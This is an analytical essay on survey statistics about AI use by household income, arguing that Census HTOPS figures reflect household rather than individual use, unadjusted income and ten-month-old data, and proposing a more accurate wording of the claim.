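*Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) reports that 77 percent of adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used AI in the last two months, compared with 42 percent of those in households earning under $25,000. The data come from HTOPS.

**Whose use does the question cover?** The survey in the Atlanta Regional Commission's *Inside Atlanta's AI Habits* asked, "have you or anyone in your household used an AI tool", and listed purposes such as finding information and helping with schoolwork. People who reported no use ticked "No one in my household has used an AI tool". A grandmother who had never used a chatbot should therefore have answered yes if a grandson living with her used one for homework.

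The 77 percent are adults who reported that someone in their household, possibly themselves, used AI. The figures are shares of adults, not households. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* converts 4.5 percent of respondents into 12 million people, which implies a total of about 267 million, roughly the number of adults in the United States.

**Does household size matter?** Larger households have more chances to say yes. If each person uses AI with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people uses it is

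household rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 40 percent, the household rate is 40 percent for someone living alone, 64 percent for two people and 78 percent for three. The first and last figures are close to the published 42 and 77 percent. So household size alone could in principle produce the whole gap, even if rich and poor individuals were equally likely to use AI.

We can also work backwards from the published rates to the individual rates they imply.

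| Possible AI users in the household | Individual rate implied by 77% | Individual rate implied by 42% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% |
| 2 | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 39% | 17% |

If households in both income groups have two possible users, individuals in the richer group are about twice as likely to use AI. If richer households have two possible users and poorer households have one, the gap shrinks to 52 percent of individuals in the richer group and 42 percent in the poorer group. If richer households have three and poorer households have one, the gap disappears.

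These calculations probably exaggerate the effect of household size, because people who live together tend to have similar habits. If either everyone in a home used AI or nobody did, the household and individual rates would be the same. Respondents may also not know whether others in their home use AI, which would make the household rate too low. Epoch AI's 2026 survey, which classed individuals by their own use, also found that ChatGPT use rose with household income. So richer people probably use AI more, but the HTOPS figures don't show how much more.

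The age pattern is weak evidence that other people's use affects the answers. Ford and Ford found that 65.1 percent of respondents in their forties reported household use, compared with 60.2 percent of those in their thirties. The older group was still more likely to report it after Ford and Ford accounted for income and education. People in their forties are more likely to live with teenagers, whose use could explain the difference, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

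Ford and Ford also estimated the income gap among otherwise similar people. Accounting for age, education, sex, race, teleworking and living in a metropolitan area reduced the gap from 37.1 to 20.9 percentage points. They did not account for household size, which could explain part of the remaining gap.

The same wording undermines another of Bailey's claims, that 62 percent of men and 53 percent of women have used AI, because respondents answered about their households, not their own use. A husband and wife who share a home should give the same answer, so the gap must come from differences in men's and women's living arrangements, or in what they know or report.

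**Is income adjusted for household size?** Income in these brackets is not adjusted. The forms for later 2025 surveys, in the Census Bureau's *High-Frequency Surveys Program, Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey*, collect total household income before taxes. On the square-root scale, a person living alone on $86,600 has the same standard of living as three people sharing $150,000, but only the larger household is in the top bracket. If the Census Bureau's *Household Pulse Survey Public Use File (PUF)* includes household size, analysts could use its individual responses to test how much the adjustment matters.

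**How old are the figures?** The Census Bureau collected the answers from June 16 to 25, 2025, but didn't publish them until April 23, 2026, in *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026). Bailey called them new a week later, when they were ten months old.

Another survey from the same month shows why a different source can't simply replace them. In Verasight's *Six-in-ten Americans used AI tools in the past month*, 61 percent of 1,500 adults said they had used AI themselves. HTOPS asked about the whole household over two months and found only about 57 percent. If both surveys had covered the same people and used the same definition of AI, the household figure could not be lower, so they must differ in whom they reached or how people understood the question.

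One possible reason is that some people may not think of virtual assistants and online translation as AI, though the HTOPS definition included them. A document from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, advises that questions about AI use should cover only conscious use and ask about specific activities.

**A newer survey measures something different.** The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that in March 2026 about 55 percent of workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. Of those workers, 30 percent hadn't used it in the last week, which leaves about 39 percent of all workers who had. The article gives results by education, sex and age but not by income. Comparing its 55 percent with the earlier 57 percent would wrongly suggest that AI use had stalled, because the 55 percent covers workers' own use on the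 job, while the 57 percent covers use by anyone in the household for any purpose.

The bureau's announcement of the May 2026 data doesn't list AI among the main topics. The Department of Commerce's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes plans for surveys in July, September and November, each with a new sample. If these repeat the 2025 question, they can show whether the income gap has changed. They can't show whether the same households have started using AI, because each survey samples different ones.

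**Are the numbers right?** The 77 percent figure is sound, but the 42 percent figure looks slightly high. USAFacts gives 76.7 and 40.2 percent for the two groups, and Ford and Ford calculate 76.3 and 39.2 percent. The differences may come from how each handled incomplete answers. Ford and Ford dropped 154 people who ticked neither "no one" nor any of the seven listed uses.

A true version of the claim would be:

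> In June 2025, about 77 percent of US adults with household incomes of $150,000 or more said they or someone in their household had used an AI tool in the previous two months, compared with about 40 percent of adults with household incomes below $25,000. Incomes are before tax and not adjusted for household size.

The tracker's sentence makes the same data look less dramatic. Ford and Ford's figures imply that the top bracket contained 19 percent of all adults and 26 percent of adults in households that used AI. The bottom bracket contained 19 percent of all adults and 13 percent of adults in those households. Both versions measure use of AI rather than gains from it.

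To test Bailey's original wording, the bureau would have to ask respondents about their own use for any purpose and publish the results by size-adjusted income.
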